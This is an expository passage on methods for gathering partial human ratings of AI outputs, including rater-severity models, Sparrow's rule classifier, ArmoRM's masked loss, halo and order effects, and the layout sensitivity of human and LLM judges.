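Primi and colleagues tested the many-facet model by deleting ratings from finished studies. In the larger study, four raters had scored the ideas of 298 people on six tasks, with an average of 74 ideas per person. The researchers kept the ratings of only two raters for each person, rotating the pairs, and compared each person's average with the adjusted score from the full data. For the most reduced version they also dropped three of the six tasks:

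| Ratings kept | Correlation without adjustment | Correlation with adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| A quarter | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The adjustment made almost no difference with complete data, because the same four raters had scored every person. When some ratings were missing, a lenient pair of raters raised all of a person's scores, and the model corrected most of that error.

These correlations are somewhat inflated, because the full-data scores include the ratings that the researchers kept. They also compare scores for people, each averaged over dozens of ideas, rather than scores for individual ideas. The nearest equivalent in AI feedback is a system's average score over many replies. A developer can prevent much of the problem by spreading each system's replies across all the raters, so that no system's score depends on one lenient pair of raters.

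In the smaller study, three raters scored two metaphors from each of 132 people. After removing a third of the ratings, Primi and colleagues found correlations of 0.90 without adjusting for rater severity and 0.93 with the adjustment. They then kept all three raters for 20 people and only one rater for everyone else, which left 43% of the data. The correlation was 0.74 with or without adjustment. Adjustment removes differences in severity, but it cannot remove the noise in a single rater's opinion, and the severity estimates are imprecise with so few ratings.

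Adjusting for rater effects can also change which AI system appears best. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) reanalysed OpenAI's ratings of news summaries from 19 sources, including language models and human writers. Fifteen raters had scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. On the raw averages, T5 ranked highest among the language models. After adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries.

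This new ranking is tentative. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model to each source because they could not estimate a joint model that included the source. The 19 sets of scores therefore do not share one estimate of each rater's severity, and a difference between two sources may partly reflect how each model set its scale. They call the results a proof of concept. Still, the reanalysis shows that a project should check how harsh each source's raters were before trusting a close ranking.

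### When the rating model is wrong

Forthmann and colleagues generated their simulated ratings from the same kind of model they used to analyse them, so the results show how well a design works if real raters fit the model. Even in their own data, they ignored the possibility that a rater was harsher about boxes than about ropes.

Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, list further assumptions that may fail. Common models treat a rater as equally severe towards everyone and unaffected by the order of the work. But a rater may tire, or may score an output lower because the one before it was excellent. Most raters in the OpenAI data scored all 19 summaries of an article, which encourages such comparisons. Mignemi and colleagues propose a model with extra terms for these effects, but a design with many missing ratings provides less data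 to estimate them. Randomising the order for each rater is easier, and it keeps any system from always following a strong competitor.

Neither creativity study could show whether a lighter workload improves the ratings. Forthmann and colleagues simulated their ratings, and Primi and colleagues reanalysed studies whose raters had already completed the full workload. If a lighter workload leaves raters less tired, the missing ratings might do less harm than calculated.

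Creativity was also the only attribute in these studies. The many-facet model can include several attributes, but like NAEP's reading scale, it usually treats them all as measures of one underlying quality. That is defensible for the OpenAI summaries, whose four scores were correlated, though a halo effect would produce the same pattern. For weakly related attributes, a developer could fit a separate judge response model for each. The developer would then have to estimate a missing accuracy score from other raters' accuracy scores alone, without using any ratings of clarity or tone.

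## Sparrow and multi-attribute reward models: training on partly labelled feedback

A reward model predicts ratings from the text of an output, so it can learn from outputs rated on only some attributes and then score outputs that nobody has rated.

In 2022, the AI company DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow on partly labelled feedback. Sparrow answered factual questions and could support its answers with excerpts from Google searches. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure close to rating each output on one attribute.

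### One rule per conversation

Sparrow's attributes were 23 rules, such as not making threats, not claiming to have a body and not offering financial advice. A rater saw one rule, tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and then judged whether Sparrow had done so, on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". Glaese and colleagues discarded the "unsure" answers and reduced the rest to "break" or "follow". They kept each rule short so that a rater could understand it without reading the others. In a separate task, raters chose the best of several possible replies, which measured overall quality.

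Raters held 14,576 of these probing conversations. DeepMind collected about 27,500 ratings on the rules in total, including some from ordinary conversations. Judging every probing conversation on every rule would have taken about 335,000 ratings, so DeepMind collected at most 8% of those. The saving in raters' time was proportionally smaller than the saving in ratings, because raters had to hold a whole conversation before judging anything.

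### A classifier that reads the rule

DeepMind trained a single classifier, which it called the rule reward model, for all the rules. With a separate classifier for each rule, some would have had very little data to learn from. The rule against sexual aggression, for example, received 284 ratings, and only about 37 of them recorded a violation.

The classifier receives the conversation, followed by a yes-or-no question about whether Sparrow followed one rule, with the rule's text included in the question. Glaese and colleagues started from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained its upper layers to give the same answers as the raters. The probability that the classifier assigns to "No" is the estimated probability that Sparrow broke the rule.

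Every rule uses the same parameters, so a rule with few ratings benefits from the ratings on other rules. For example, ratings about insults can improve the classifier's judgments about hateful language. Such a rule also benefits because Chinchilla had learned roughly what words such as "threatening" mean before it was trained on any ratings. Extra rules need little extra computing, since the software can process the conversation once and reuse the result for each rule.

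The classifier could then score every new reply on all the rules, even though raters had judged most conversations on very few. In its strongest version, Sparrow drafted eight replies and showed the user the one with the highest value of

preference × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where "preference" is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the reply's predicted popularity, and pᵢ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule i. This average makes a single violation fairly cheap. If a reply has a 99% chance of following each of 22 rules and a 10% chance of following the last, the second factor is 0.90, compared with 0.99 for a reply that is safe on all 23. A much more popular reply could still win despite probably breaking a rule. A developer who considers one attribute essential should therefore give it more weight or make it a strict requirement.

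Later reward models extend the idea of supplying the rule as text. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 principles, such as favouring clear language without jargon, and trained a model to score replies by whichever principle it is given. They found that existing reward models adapted poorly to new principles and theirs did much better. However, the correct answers in their test came from four LLM judges, and human checkers only confirmed or rejected them, so the test mainly measures agreement with other language models. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a form of such rewards that is now common. A rubric lists several criteria for a prompt, an evaluator scores the reply on each one, and the reward is the weighted sum Σ wₖsₖ, where sₖ is the score on criterion k and wₖ is its weight.

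### Specific rules against one general rule

Glaese and colleagues also tested whether specific rules work better than a single rule against harmful statements. Raters held 1,078 conversations with a version of the chatbot that had not been trained on feedback. In 538 of them, the rater tried to make the chatbot break one specific rule. In the other 540, the rater tried to make it break the general rule, and the instructions listed the specific harms.

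Different raters then together judged every conversation on every rule. To avoid fatigue, each rater judged a conversation on at most five rules, and two raters covered each rule. This resembles a planned missing data design in which several short forms together cover every attribute of an output.

| | Specific rules | General rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.53 | 0.37 |
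| Classifier accuracy (AUC), all training conversations | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Classifier accuracy (AUC), half the training conversations | 0.81 | 0.69 |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. To compare the two approaches on the same task, the researchers merged the specific judgments into a single answer about whether Sparrow had broken any specific harm rule. The higher agreement suggests that raters answer narrow questions more consistently because they find it easier to do so. Some of the difference could come from the merging, since the merged answer draws on many judgments and the general answer on only one.

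AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a higher risk score to a random conversation with a violation than to a random one without. Both classifiers used the 538 conversations about specific rules. The general classifier learned only from whether Sparrow had broken any rule. The rule reward model learned from the answer for each rule, and its overall risk score was the highest probability it estimated for any rule. The general classifier also had a different kind of output layer, so the gap in AUC may not come entirely from the rules.

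The experiment also provides little evidence about missing labels. Every conversation had ratings on all the rules, and the smaller training set contained half the conversations, not half the ratings for each one. The experiment supports asking specific questions, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a project loses by asking only some of them about each output.

Raters were also more likely to make the chatbot break a specific rule when they were targeting it. The effect was especially clear for financial advice, which raters given the general rule seldom thought of even though their instructions mentioned it. But at least 19 of the conversations aimed at the general rule, or about 3%, revealed harms that none of the specific rules covered. A project that divides safety into narrow attributes could therefore keep a general safety question on some forms to catch problems its designers did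 not foresee.

### The 8% violation rate

When people tried to make the strongest version of Sparrow break a specific rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. This figure covers 18 of the 23 rules and excludes conversations that raters marked as unsure. The person who made each attempt also judged whether it succeeded.

Training reduced violations of most rules, but not of those on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest that one reason was a shortage of ratings, because they had limited collection for distressing or sensitive rules. They also suspect that Google search results often gave convincing support for bad answers, and that raters who had never worked with the rules sometimes preferred replies that broke them.

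The number of ratings explains only part of the pattern. The rule on medical advice had 1,168 ratings and still did not improve. The rules on threats and sexual aggression had only 517 and 284, but are not among the five failures. Some rules may be harder to judge. Raters agreed relatively little about microaggressions, for example, and more ratings from people who disagree would not give the classifier a clear standard to learn.

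### Why Sparrow's gaps are not random

In Sparrow's data, unlike in a randomised design, the assigned rule shaped the content of the conversation. When a conversation was rated for financial advice, the rater had usually spent it trying to get Sparrow to give some. The 16% violation rate for that rule therefore measures how often Sparrow broke it when raters were trying to make it do so, not how often it gave financial advice in ordinary use or in conversations about other rules.

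This problem is less serious for training than it looks, because the full text of every conversation is available. If the text fully explained the connection between the assigned rule and the judgment, the ratings would be missing at random. A classifier that takes the text as input could then, in principle, learn the right relationship.

But the judgment also depends on the rater. Someone who has worked hard to provoke a violation may be quicker to see one than a neutral reader would be. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) analyses the wider problem of having the same people write the prompts and judge the replies. In its example, medical experts ask about specialised topics, receive replies full of jargon, and like such replies more than other users would. A model trained without information about who is judging may learn to score these replies higher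 for their jargon, whoever the user is.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also point out that a model needs training data with different combinations of features to learn their separate effects. If nearly all conversations about investments have ratings for financial advice but few have ratings for insults, a classifier has little training data on what counts as an insult in a discussion of investments and has to extrapolate from other topics.

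DeepMind collected ratings from many versions of the chatbot as research progressed, and it targeted the more harmful rules later. In these ratings, the violation rate was 41% for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions and 9% for the rule against threats. Part of that gap may reflect which versions raters tested, so the two percentages are not a fair comparison of the rules.

Raters could also skip tasks and rules that distressed them. When a rater skips a rule before starting a conversation, the gap in the data depends on the rule, which is known. When judging existing conversations, however, raters read the text before deciding whether to continue, and two reported skipping a conversation because of its sexual content. These gaps can depend on what the ratings are meant to measure. Suppose 20 of 100 conversations contain sexual aggression, and raters skip half of those 20 but none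 of the others. The remaining ratings would include 10 violations in 90 conversations, or 11% instead of 20%.

A developer should still let raters skip, but can record which conversations they skip and offer those to raters willing to judge them. To reduce the other problems, the developer can have one rater try to make the model break an assigned rule, and have different raters judge the conversation on rules selected at random, independently of the assigned rule. The judges should not know which rule was assigned.

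### Pooling datasets with different attributes

Developers also end up with partly labelled feedback when they combine datasets from projects that asked about different attributes. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, did this to train ArmoRM, a reward model that predicts 19 attributes. They combined eight datasets:

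| Dataset | Approximate size | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | one score |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | safe or unsafe |
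| Three smaller datasets | 30,400 in total | one attribute each |

Labelling every output on all 19 attributes would produce about 11.1 million labels. The pooled data contain about 1.9 million, or 17%. The 19 attributes form 171 pairs, but only 30 of these pairs have both attributes labelled on the same outputs, because both come from the same dataset. The other 141 are like pairs of questions that never appear together in a split questionnaire. Their correlations cannot be estimated from the data without further assumptions.

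### The masked loss

A reward model learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the labels. A masked loss counts only the attributes that have labels. For one output it is

L = Σ mₖ(pₖ − rₖ)² / Σ mₖ

where pₖ is the predicted score for attribute k, rₖ is the label, and mₖ is 1 if the label exists and 0 if it does not. As an invented example, take a reply with labels on two of HelpSteer's five attributes, on a scale from 0 to 1:

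| Attribute | Label | Prediction | Squared error | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| Correctness | – | 0.90 | – | 0 |
| Coherence | – | 0.60 | – | 0 |
| Complexity | – | 0.40 | – | 0 |
| Verbosity | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.0100 | 1 |

The loss is (0.0625 + 0.0100) / 2 = 0.036. The next training step pushes the helpfulness prediction up and the verbosity prediction down. It does not directly correct the other three predictions, whether they are right or wrong. If the software treated the missing scores as zeros, the loss would be 0.28, and about 95% of it would come from those three zeros. Training would then mostly teach the model to give low scores for correctness, coherence and complexity.

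Dividing by the number of labels gives every output the same total weight, so a label counts for more if it is the only one on its output than if it is one of five. This makes no difference if every form has the same length, but a developer with forms of different lengths should decide whether to weight outputs or labels equally.

### Learning each attribute from the text

ArmoRM uses a language model with 8 billion parameters to turn each prompt and reply into a long list of numbers, called features. The predicted score for attribute k is a weighted sum of these features. Wang, Xiong and colleagues left the language model unchanged and trained only the weights. The total loss is therefore

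Σₖ Σᵢ (wₖ · fᵢ − rᵢₖ)²

where fᵢ contains the features of output i, wₖ contains the weights for attribute k, and the inner sum includes only the outputs with a label for that attribute. Each set of weights appears in only one of the inner sums, so this is the same as running 19 separate regressions. Adding a million verbosity labels would not change the predictions for helpfulness at all.

This limits what a project can gain by splitting attributes. Suppose a project can collect 5,000 labels across five attributes. It could label 1,000 outputs completely, or 2,500 outputs on two random attributes each. Either way, each attribute gets 1,000 labels, so separate regressions should learn it about equally well, and the second plan only gives raters 1,500 more outputs to read. Splitting is more promising if training also changes the language model's layers, as in Sparrow's rule reward model. Those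 layers would then learn from 2,500 outputs instead of 1,000, and labels on one attribute could improve the features used for another.

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) provides some evidence on how many labels separate regressions need. Dorka used the same 19 attributes but at most 60,000 labels for each, less than half of the pooled labels. The resulting model, which predicts a range of possible scores instead of a single one, scored 91.2 on the four main categories of RewardBench, compared with 90.8 for ArmoRM. RewardBench tests how often a reward model gives the better of two replies the higher score. Dorka also changed the method, so the result does not isolate the effect of using fewer labels, but it suggests that the largest datasets contained more labels than this kind of model needed.

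ArmoRM ranks replies by combining its 19 predictions into one score. A small additional network sets each attribute's weight based on the prompt, so safety can count for more when a question is dangerous than when it is about algebra. This network learns from ten datasets of reply pairs with the better reply marked. Several of these datasets, including HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, also supplied labels for the 19 attributes.

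Wang, Xiong and colleagues also found that most of the scores rose with verbosity. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted score had zero correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback's outputs. But UltraFeedback has no verbosity labels, so the correction relies on predicted verbosity. Two predictions from the same features can share errors, so their correlation may differ from the correlation between raters' own scores.

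### Results and ablations

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the full version of RewardBench. The conventional reward model whose underlying language model ArmoRM reuses scored 83.6, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. This shows that a model can learn from a table with most of its labels missing and still rank replies well. It does not show how much the missing labels hurt performance, since there was no complete version of the table to compare with. The improvement over the conventional model could also come from the extra data or from the network that sets the weights.

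Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, used the same pooled data to train a model that can represent disagreement among raters. During training, the software adds random noise to the labels, and the model learns to predict that noise. The masked loss compares the predicted noise with the added noise only for attributes with labels. To score a new reply, the model starts with pure noise and removes it in steps until it has a score for each attribute. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 sets of scores, which may form separate clusters if raters would probably disagree.

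The diffusion model averaged 66.2 on six measures from five benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for ArmoRM. More than half of this lead comes from one benchmark, RMB, where the diffusion model scored 78.0 and ArmoRM 64.6. Without RMB, the averages are 63.9 and 61.9. ArmoRM scored slightly higher on RewardBench v2, 66.5 to 65.6. Both models learned from partly labelled data, so the comparison tests the new method but not the effect of missing labels.

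An ablation removes or changes one part of a system to see how much it matters. Wang, He and colleagues ran two that are closely related to the question of missing labels. In one, the trained model scored 65.6 on RewardBench v2 when it generated scores for all 19 attributes together, and 65.1 when it generated them in the groups that had appeared together in training. The researchers take this as a sign that the model benefits from relationships among attributes. But its benchmark score varied with a standard deviation of 0.52 when they changed only the random numbers, so the difference may be chance.

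In the other ablation, a model trained on 284,000 outputs from the pooled data scored 63.9 on RewardBench v2. A model trained on 240,000 outputs from UltraFeedback alone, with five attributes, scored 54.6. Such a large gap between training sets of similar size is a good argument for pooling. However, the pooled data also had more varied texts, tasks and judges, so the extra attributes may not have caused the gap.

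Neither ablation removes labels from outputs that had them. HelpSteer would allow a direct test, because all its outputs have labels on the same five attributes. A researcher could hide three random labels per output, train one model on the remaining two and another on all five, and compare their predictions on new outputs. Comparing the first model with a third, trained on all five labels for 40% of the outputs, would show whether it is better to spread the same number of labels over more outputs.

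### What masking leaves out

A masked loss stops missing labels from distorting training, but it doesn't recover the information they would have contained. ArmoRM predicts each attribute from the text alone. If a rater has given a reply a low score for correctness, ArmoRM can't use that score when it estimates the reply's helpfulness, even though the two are usually correlated. LLM-Rubric and Marformer, by contrast, predict one rating from others.

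The diffusion model is a partial exception. During training, its input includes noisy versions of all the labels on an output, so it can learn that a high score for correctness tends to come with a high score for helpfulness. It can learn such relationships directly only between attributes that were labelled on the same outputs. When it scores a new reply, every attribute starts as noise, so the model still doesn't use a rater's actual score.

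Masking also does not remove differences between datasets. Code readability, for example, has labels only on answers to programming questions, so a model's code readability score for a poem has no basis in the training data. The weighting network can learn to ignore such scores, but only from preferences.

Attributes with the same name can have different meanings. HelpSteer's helpfulness scores come from about 200 people in the US, while UltraFeedback's come from GPT-4, which followed different instructions. Wang, Xiong and colleagues converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1, so a 3 on HelpSteer's scale from 0 to 4 became 0.75, and a 7 on UltraFeedback's scale from 1 to 10 became 0.67. This matches the ends of the scales but can't correct for one group of judges being harsher than the other, so the researchers treated the two kinds of helpfulness as separate attributes.

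This avoids mixing two standards, but 240,000 labels from UltraFeedback then contribute nothing to the model's estimate of helpfulness as HelpSteer's raters understood it. Having both groups judge a shared set of outputs would show how their standards differ, just as shared responses show which creativity raters are harsh. Researchers who plan which labels will be missing can avoid most of this difficulty by giving all raters the same definitions and assigning attributes at random across every kind of output.

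## What changes when attributes are shown together: experiments on generated text and tweets

Random assignment gives every form a similar mix of outputs and raters, but the attributes shown together still differ between forms. One rater may score a reply's accuracy alongside its tone, while another scores accuracy alongside the likelihood of harm. A split design treats both scores as measures of the same attribute. They are not fully comparable if the other attributes on the form change how raters score accuracy, which is called a context effect.

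### How attributes interfere with each other

The general impression behind a halo effect can come from the whole reply or from one striking attribute. For example, someone who enjoys a reply's friendly tone may give it an extra point for accuracy without checking the facts. A rater who can't tell two attributes apart will also give them similar scores.

Contrast has the opposite effect. When two similar attributes appear side by side, raters may look for a difference between them and exaggerate it. For example, a rater who sees "accuracy" next to "completeness" may assume that a mistake should count against only one of them.

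The order of the attributes also matters. Raters can use the first score as a reference point for the later ones, and they may give the first attribute more thought. On a long form, they can tire and answer the last questions less carefully.

Halo pulls an output's scores together, which raises the correlations between attributes but can leave their averages unchanged. Contrast lowers the correlations. Order and fatigue can shift the average of an attribute that comes late on the form and make its scores noisier. These effects can partly cancel out, so a small overall change does not prove that each one is small.

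### Real relationships and rater error

Researchers often infer a halo effect from high correlations alone. In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), evaluators scored ten AI products on nine attributes, and eight had correlations of at least 0.93 with the total. The paper explains these correlations by the overall impression each product's demonstration made, and recommends separate sessions or specialist panels for different attributes. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) likewise reports a pronounced halo effect because many of the scores for conversations about films merged into one general signal of quality.

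However, a well-made product may really be good in most respects. Psychologists call the correlation from this real overlap true halo, and the correlation that raters add illusory halo. *Nature and consequences of halo error* argues that researchers have not managed to separate the two, and suggests a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research.

True halo may have little influence on the scores. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes in which the real relationships between traits varied widely. The correlations in their ratings changed only slightly, and only extreme differences between the tapes produced a reliable change. If raters of AI outputs behave the same way, the correlation between their accuracy and tone scores will reflect the raters more than the replies.

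An experiment can get around this problem by having people score attributes of the same outputs both together and separately. The real relationships between the attributes stay the same, so a change in the correlations must come from the procedure. Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, in *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores*, compared six groups of raters who scored pupils' essays. Four groups each scored a single attribute, one group scored several, and one gave only an overall score. They found evidence of illusory halo when one rater gave several scores, and could distinguish at most two underlying qualities in the scores.

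Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, ran a similar comparison with 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles. Online workers rated coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality from 1 to 5, either in five separate tasks or all in one. The "spread" in the table is the variance among the scores that one worker gave one text on different attributes:

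| | Separate tasks | One task |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews: average score | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| Reviews: spread across attributes | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Profiles: average score | 3.43 | 3.45 |
| Profiles: spread across attributes | 0.56 | 0.40 |

The averages hardly moved, but the spread fell by 37% for reviews and 28% for profiles. Workers also used a narrower range of scores in the joint task, which made their scores for different texts more alike. But the variance between texts fell by only 21% for reviews and 11% for profiles, so the narrower range does not fully explain the change. A rough calculation from these figures puts the average correlation between two attributes at a little over 0.5 in the separate tasks and almost 0.7 in the joint task.

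Some of this increase may not be halo. Ito and Kashima released the separate tasks on different days, so a worker's scores for one text also varied because the worker changed their mind or forgot the text. A full set of separate scores also cost twice as much, because workers earned $0.02 for each separate score and $0.05 for all five together.

Shorter forms may also make raters agree more. *Optimizing assessors' mental workload in rater-based assessment*, a review of research on medical training, describes an experiment by Tavares and colleagues (2016) that randomly assigned experienced assessors to rate videos of clinical encounters on either two or seven attributes. Those who rated two agreed more. This is more direct evidence for short rating forms than the survey experiments on questionnaire length. The reason is less clear, because rating only two attributes did not measurably reduce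 the assessors' mental workload.

### Three attributes of generated text

*RankME* (Novikova et al., 2018) tested whether separate tasks help people judge generated text. It used 100 texts from each of three systems that turn structured data into sentences. Three online workers judged each text on informativeness (does it include all the useful information in the data?), naturalness (could a native speaker have written it?) and overall quality.

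In one setup, workers judged all three attributes in a single task. In the other, each attribute had its own task. Novikova and colleagues tried both setups with a six-point Likert scale and with two methods that have no fixed upper limit. In one of these, which they named RankME, workers score each text relative to a reference text and also rank the competing texts. The table gives the results for the Likert scale and RankME. Agreement is the intraclass correlation:

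| | Likert, together | Likert, separate | RankME, together | RankME, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlation** | | | | |
| Naturalness and quality | 0.54 | −0.01 | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| Informativeness and quality | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Naturalness and informativeness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| **Agreement between workers** | | | | |
| Naturalness | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
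| Quality | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

When workers judged the attributes separately, the correlation between naturalness and quality on the Likert scale disappeared, but the correlation between informativeness and quality rose from 0.00 to 0.54. Halo alone cannot explain this, because it would make every correlation fall. Workers seem to have changed what they meant by "quality", from how natural the text sounded in the joint task to how much information it contained in the separate task.

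The experiment confounds separating the tasks with hiding the source data. Workers in the joint task could see the data while judging all three attributes. In the separate tasks, Novikova and colleagues hid it from workers judging naturalness, because nobody needs it to decide whether a sentence sounds natural. Either change, or both, could therefore have lowered naturalness's correlations. A separate naturalness task with the data on screen would have distinguished these explanations. Novikova and colleagues suspect that informativeness and quality stayed related because workers saw the data for both.

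The confound does not explain the other changes. Workers always had the source data when they judged quality, but their agreement on it still rose from 0.02 to 0.41 on the Likert scale when they judged it separately. Agreement on informativeness fell from 0.93 to 0.78 on the same scale but rose with the other two methods.

The low agreement is also the best evidence of halo in this experiment. If workers barely agree about which texts are natural or good, real differences between the texts cannot produce a high correlation between the two attributes. The highest correlation they can produce is the square root of the product of the two agreement figures. For naturalness and quality in the joint Likert task, this is √(0.07 × 0.02) = 0.04, or about 0.10 if three workers' scores are averaged. Most of the observed correlation of 0.54 must therefore come from individual workers, either because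 each had a personal impression of a text or because some were generous on both attributes.

The same limit makes the drop to −0.01 less impressive. If different workers did the separate tasks, even a perfect relationship between naturalness and quality would have produced a correlation of at most √(0.12 × 0.41) = 0.22 between single Likert scores. For RankME the limit is 0.53, so its correlation of −0.04 is better evidence that the two attributes are nearly unrelated.

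### Five layouts for the same tweets

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested the effect of layout on labels and on the classifiers that learn from them. They recruited 917 American raters and randomly assigned each to one of five layouts. The raters decided whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Every layout covered the same 3,000 tweets, with three raters per tweet, and each rater saw up to 50 tweets:

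| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

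The share of tweets with a given label varied by about seven percentage points across layouts. The single screen produced the lowest share for both labels. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is the most common in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks.

The researchers offer two explanations for the low figures but could not separate them. Raters may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing both labels together may have made them focus too much on the distinction, a contrast effect. Raters also ticked boxes in this layout, whereas they answered yes or no to each label in the others. The effect of putting attributes on one screen could be smaller on a form that requires a score for every attribute, because raters could not stop after one.

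The order of the questions also affected the labels. Raters labeled more tweets as hate speech when they considered hate speech first, both within each tweet (29.6% against 28.2%) and across the whole task (33.5% against 31.8%). The share labeled offensive differed only across the whole task, where it fell from 59.0% to 54.4% when offensive language came second. Kern and colleagues suggest that raters were bored or tired by the second pass, but they did not test this.

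The direction of such effects is hard to predict, so a developer can't apply a correction from one project to another. Kern and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment by Beck and others, in which a single screen produced more offensive-language labels (40.0%) than two screens did (34% to 35%). Moving hate speech from first to second place in that experiment reduced its share from 46.6% to 39.3%.

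Different layouts also led to different labels for the same tweets. Kern and colleagues took the majority label from each layout and compared layouts using Krippendorff's alpha. For offensive language, labels from the single screen agreed with those from the other layouts at about 0.65 on average, while labels from the other layouts agreed with each other at about 0.72. Most of the disagreement comes from differences between raters, since two groups of three would disagree about many tweets even on identical screens. The gap between the two averages is therefore a better measure of the single screen's effect than the 0.65 alone.

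The researchers then trained ten models on the labels from each layout and tested them on labels from all five layouts. The models were versions of BERT, a language model often used for classification. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on tweets with the label and the accuracy on tweets without it. For offensive language, it was 0.772 for models trained on labels from the single screen and between 0.792 and 0.802 for the others. For hate speech, it ranged from 0.681 to 0.704, and the models trained on single-screen labels were in the middle.

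These differences are modest, and no layout was best overall. Every model scored lower on test labels from some layouts, but models did not score higher on test labels from the layout they were trained on. A developer who compares two classifiers using test labels from different layouts could mistake a difference in layout for a difference in quality.

### Layout effects in LLM judges

If LLM judges were less sensitive to layout than people, developers could use them to avoid the problem. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (September 2026), Reiter, Kern and colleagues gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven language models. Each model labelled every tweet three times under each of twelve designs. The designs varied whether the model labelled offensive language and hate speech together or separately, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence.

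The models were consistent across repeated runs of the same design, with a median agreement of 0.91 on a version of kappa. The median fell to 0.76 when the design changed, a problem that rerunning the same prompt would not have revealed.

Six of the twelve designs left out the confidence score, as the human layouts had, so they give the closest comparison with people. The standard deviation of the share of tweets labelled offensive was 4.6 percentage points across the models' designs and 3.3 across the human layouts. For hate speech, the figures were 5.1 and 2.7. Reiter and colleagues also calculated design effects, the total variance of an estimate divided by the variance expected from sampling tweets alone. The design effects were 13 to 15 for the human layouts. Across all twelve designs, the models' design effects were 58 for offensive language and 46 for hate speech, and they rose to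 77 and 111 when the choice of model was included.

This does not show that a language model is easier to influence than a person, because each human figure averages about 180 people, whose individual reactions to a layout partly cancel out, while a model's reaction affects every label it gives. The comparison still matters to a developer choosing between one LLM judge and a large group of raters.

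Asking for the hate speech and offensive language labels together lowered the share of tweets that people marked as offensive by 6 percentage points, but raised the models' share by 2.7 points when offensive language came first. The tasks differed, because people ticked boxes while models had to state a label for each attribute. For hate speech, the models' average effect was 2.3 points with offensive language first, with a standard deviation across models of about 6 points. Developers therefore cannot use a pilot with human raters to predict how an LLM judge will respond to a new form.

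### LLM judges that mix up attributes

LLM judges also confuse attributes. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) found this in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* by editing texts to damage particular attributes. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports that when a model scores several attributes in one response, its earlier scores affect the later ones enough to make the scores less accurate. This is plausible, since each new word a model writes depends on the words before it.

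Developers can avoid the influence of earlier scores by asking about one attribute per request. However, Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, found that LLM judges mixed up attributes even then. Their measure, CorrGap, compares easy and difficult cases. To test a judge's relevance scores for summaries, for example, they proceed as follows:

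1. They sort the summaries into those whose human score for relevance is close to their scores on the other attributes, and those where it is very different.
2. They do this separately at each level of relevance, so that both groups contain a similar range of relevance scores.
3. In each group, they calculate the correlation between the judge's relevance scores and the human ones.
4. They take the difference between the two correlations, ignoring its sign.

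A judge that considers only relevance should do about equally well in both groups. If fluency also influences its ratings, it will do worse on summaries that are fluent but irrelevant.

Li and Chaturvedi tested ten language models on summaries, conversations and stories. When a model wrote out its reasoning and scored one attribute at a time, its average CorrGap was between 0.14 and 0.22. For consistency with the source, the general judges had a CorrGap of 0.12 to 0.22, compared with 0.05 to 0.06 for a method that only checks facts. CorrGap ignores the sign, so chance alone keeps it above zero and small values mean little. Every statistically significant gap was in the expected direction.

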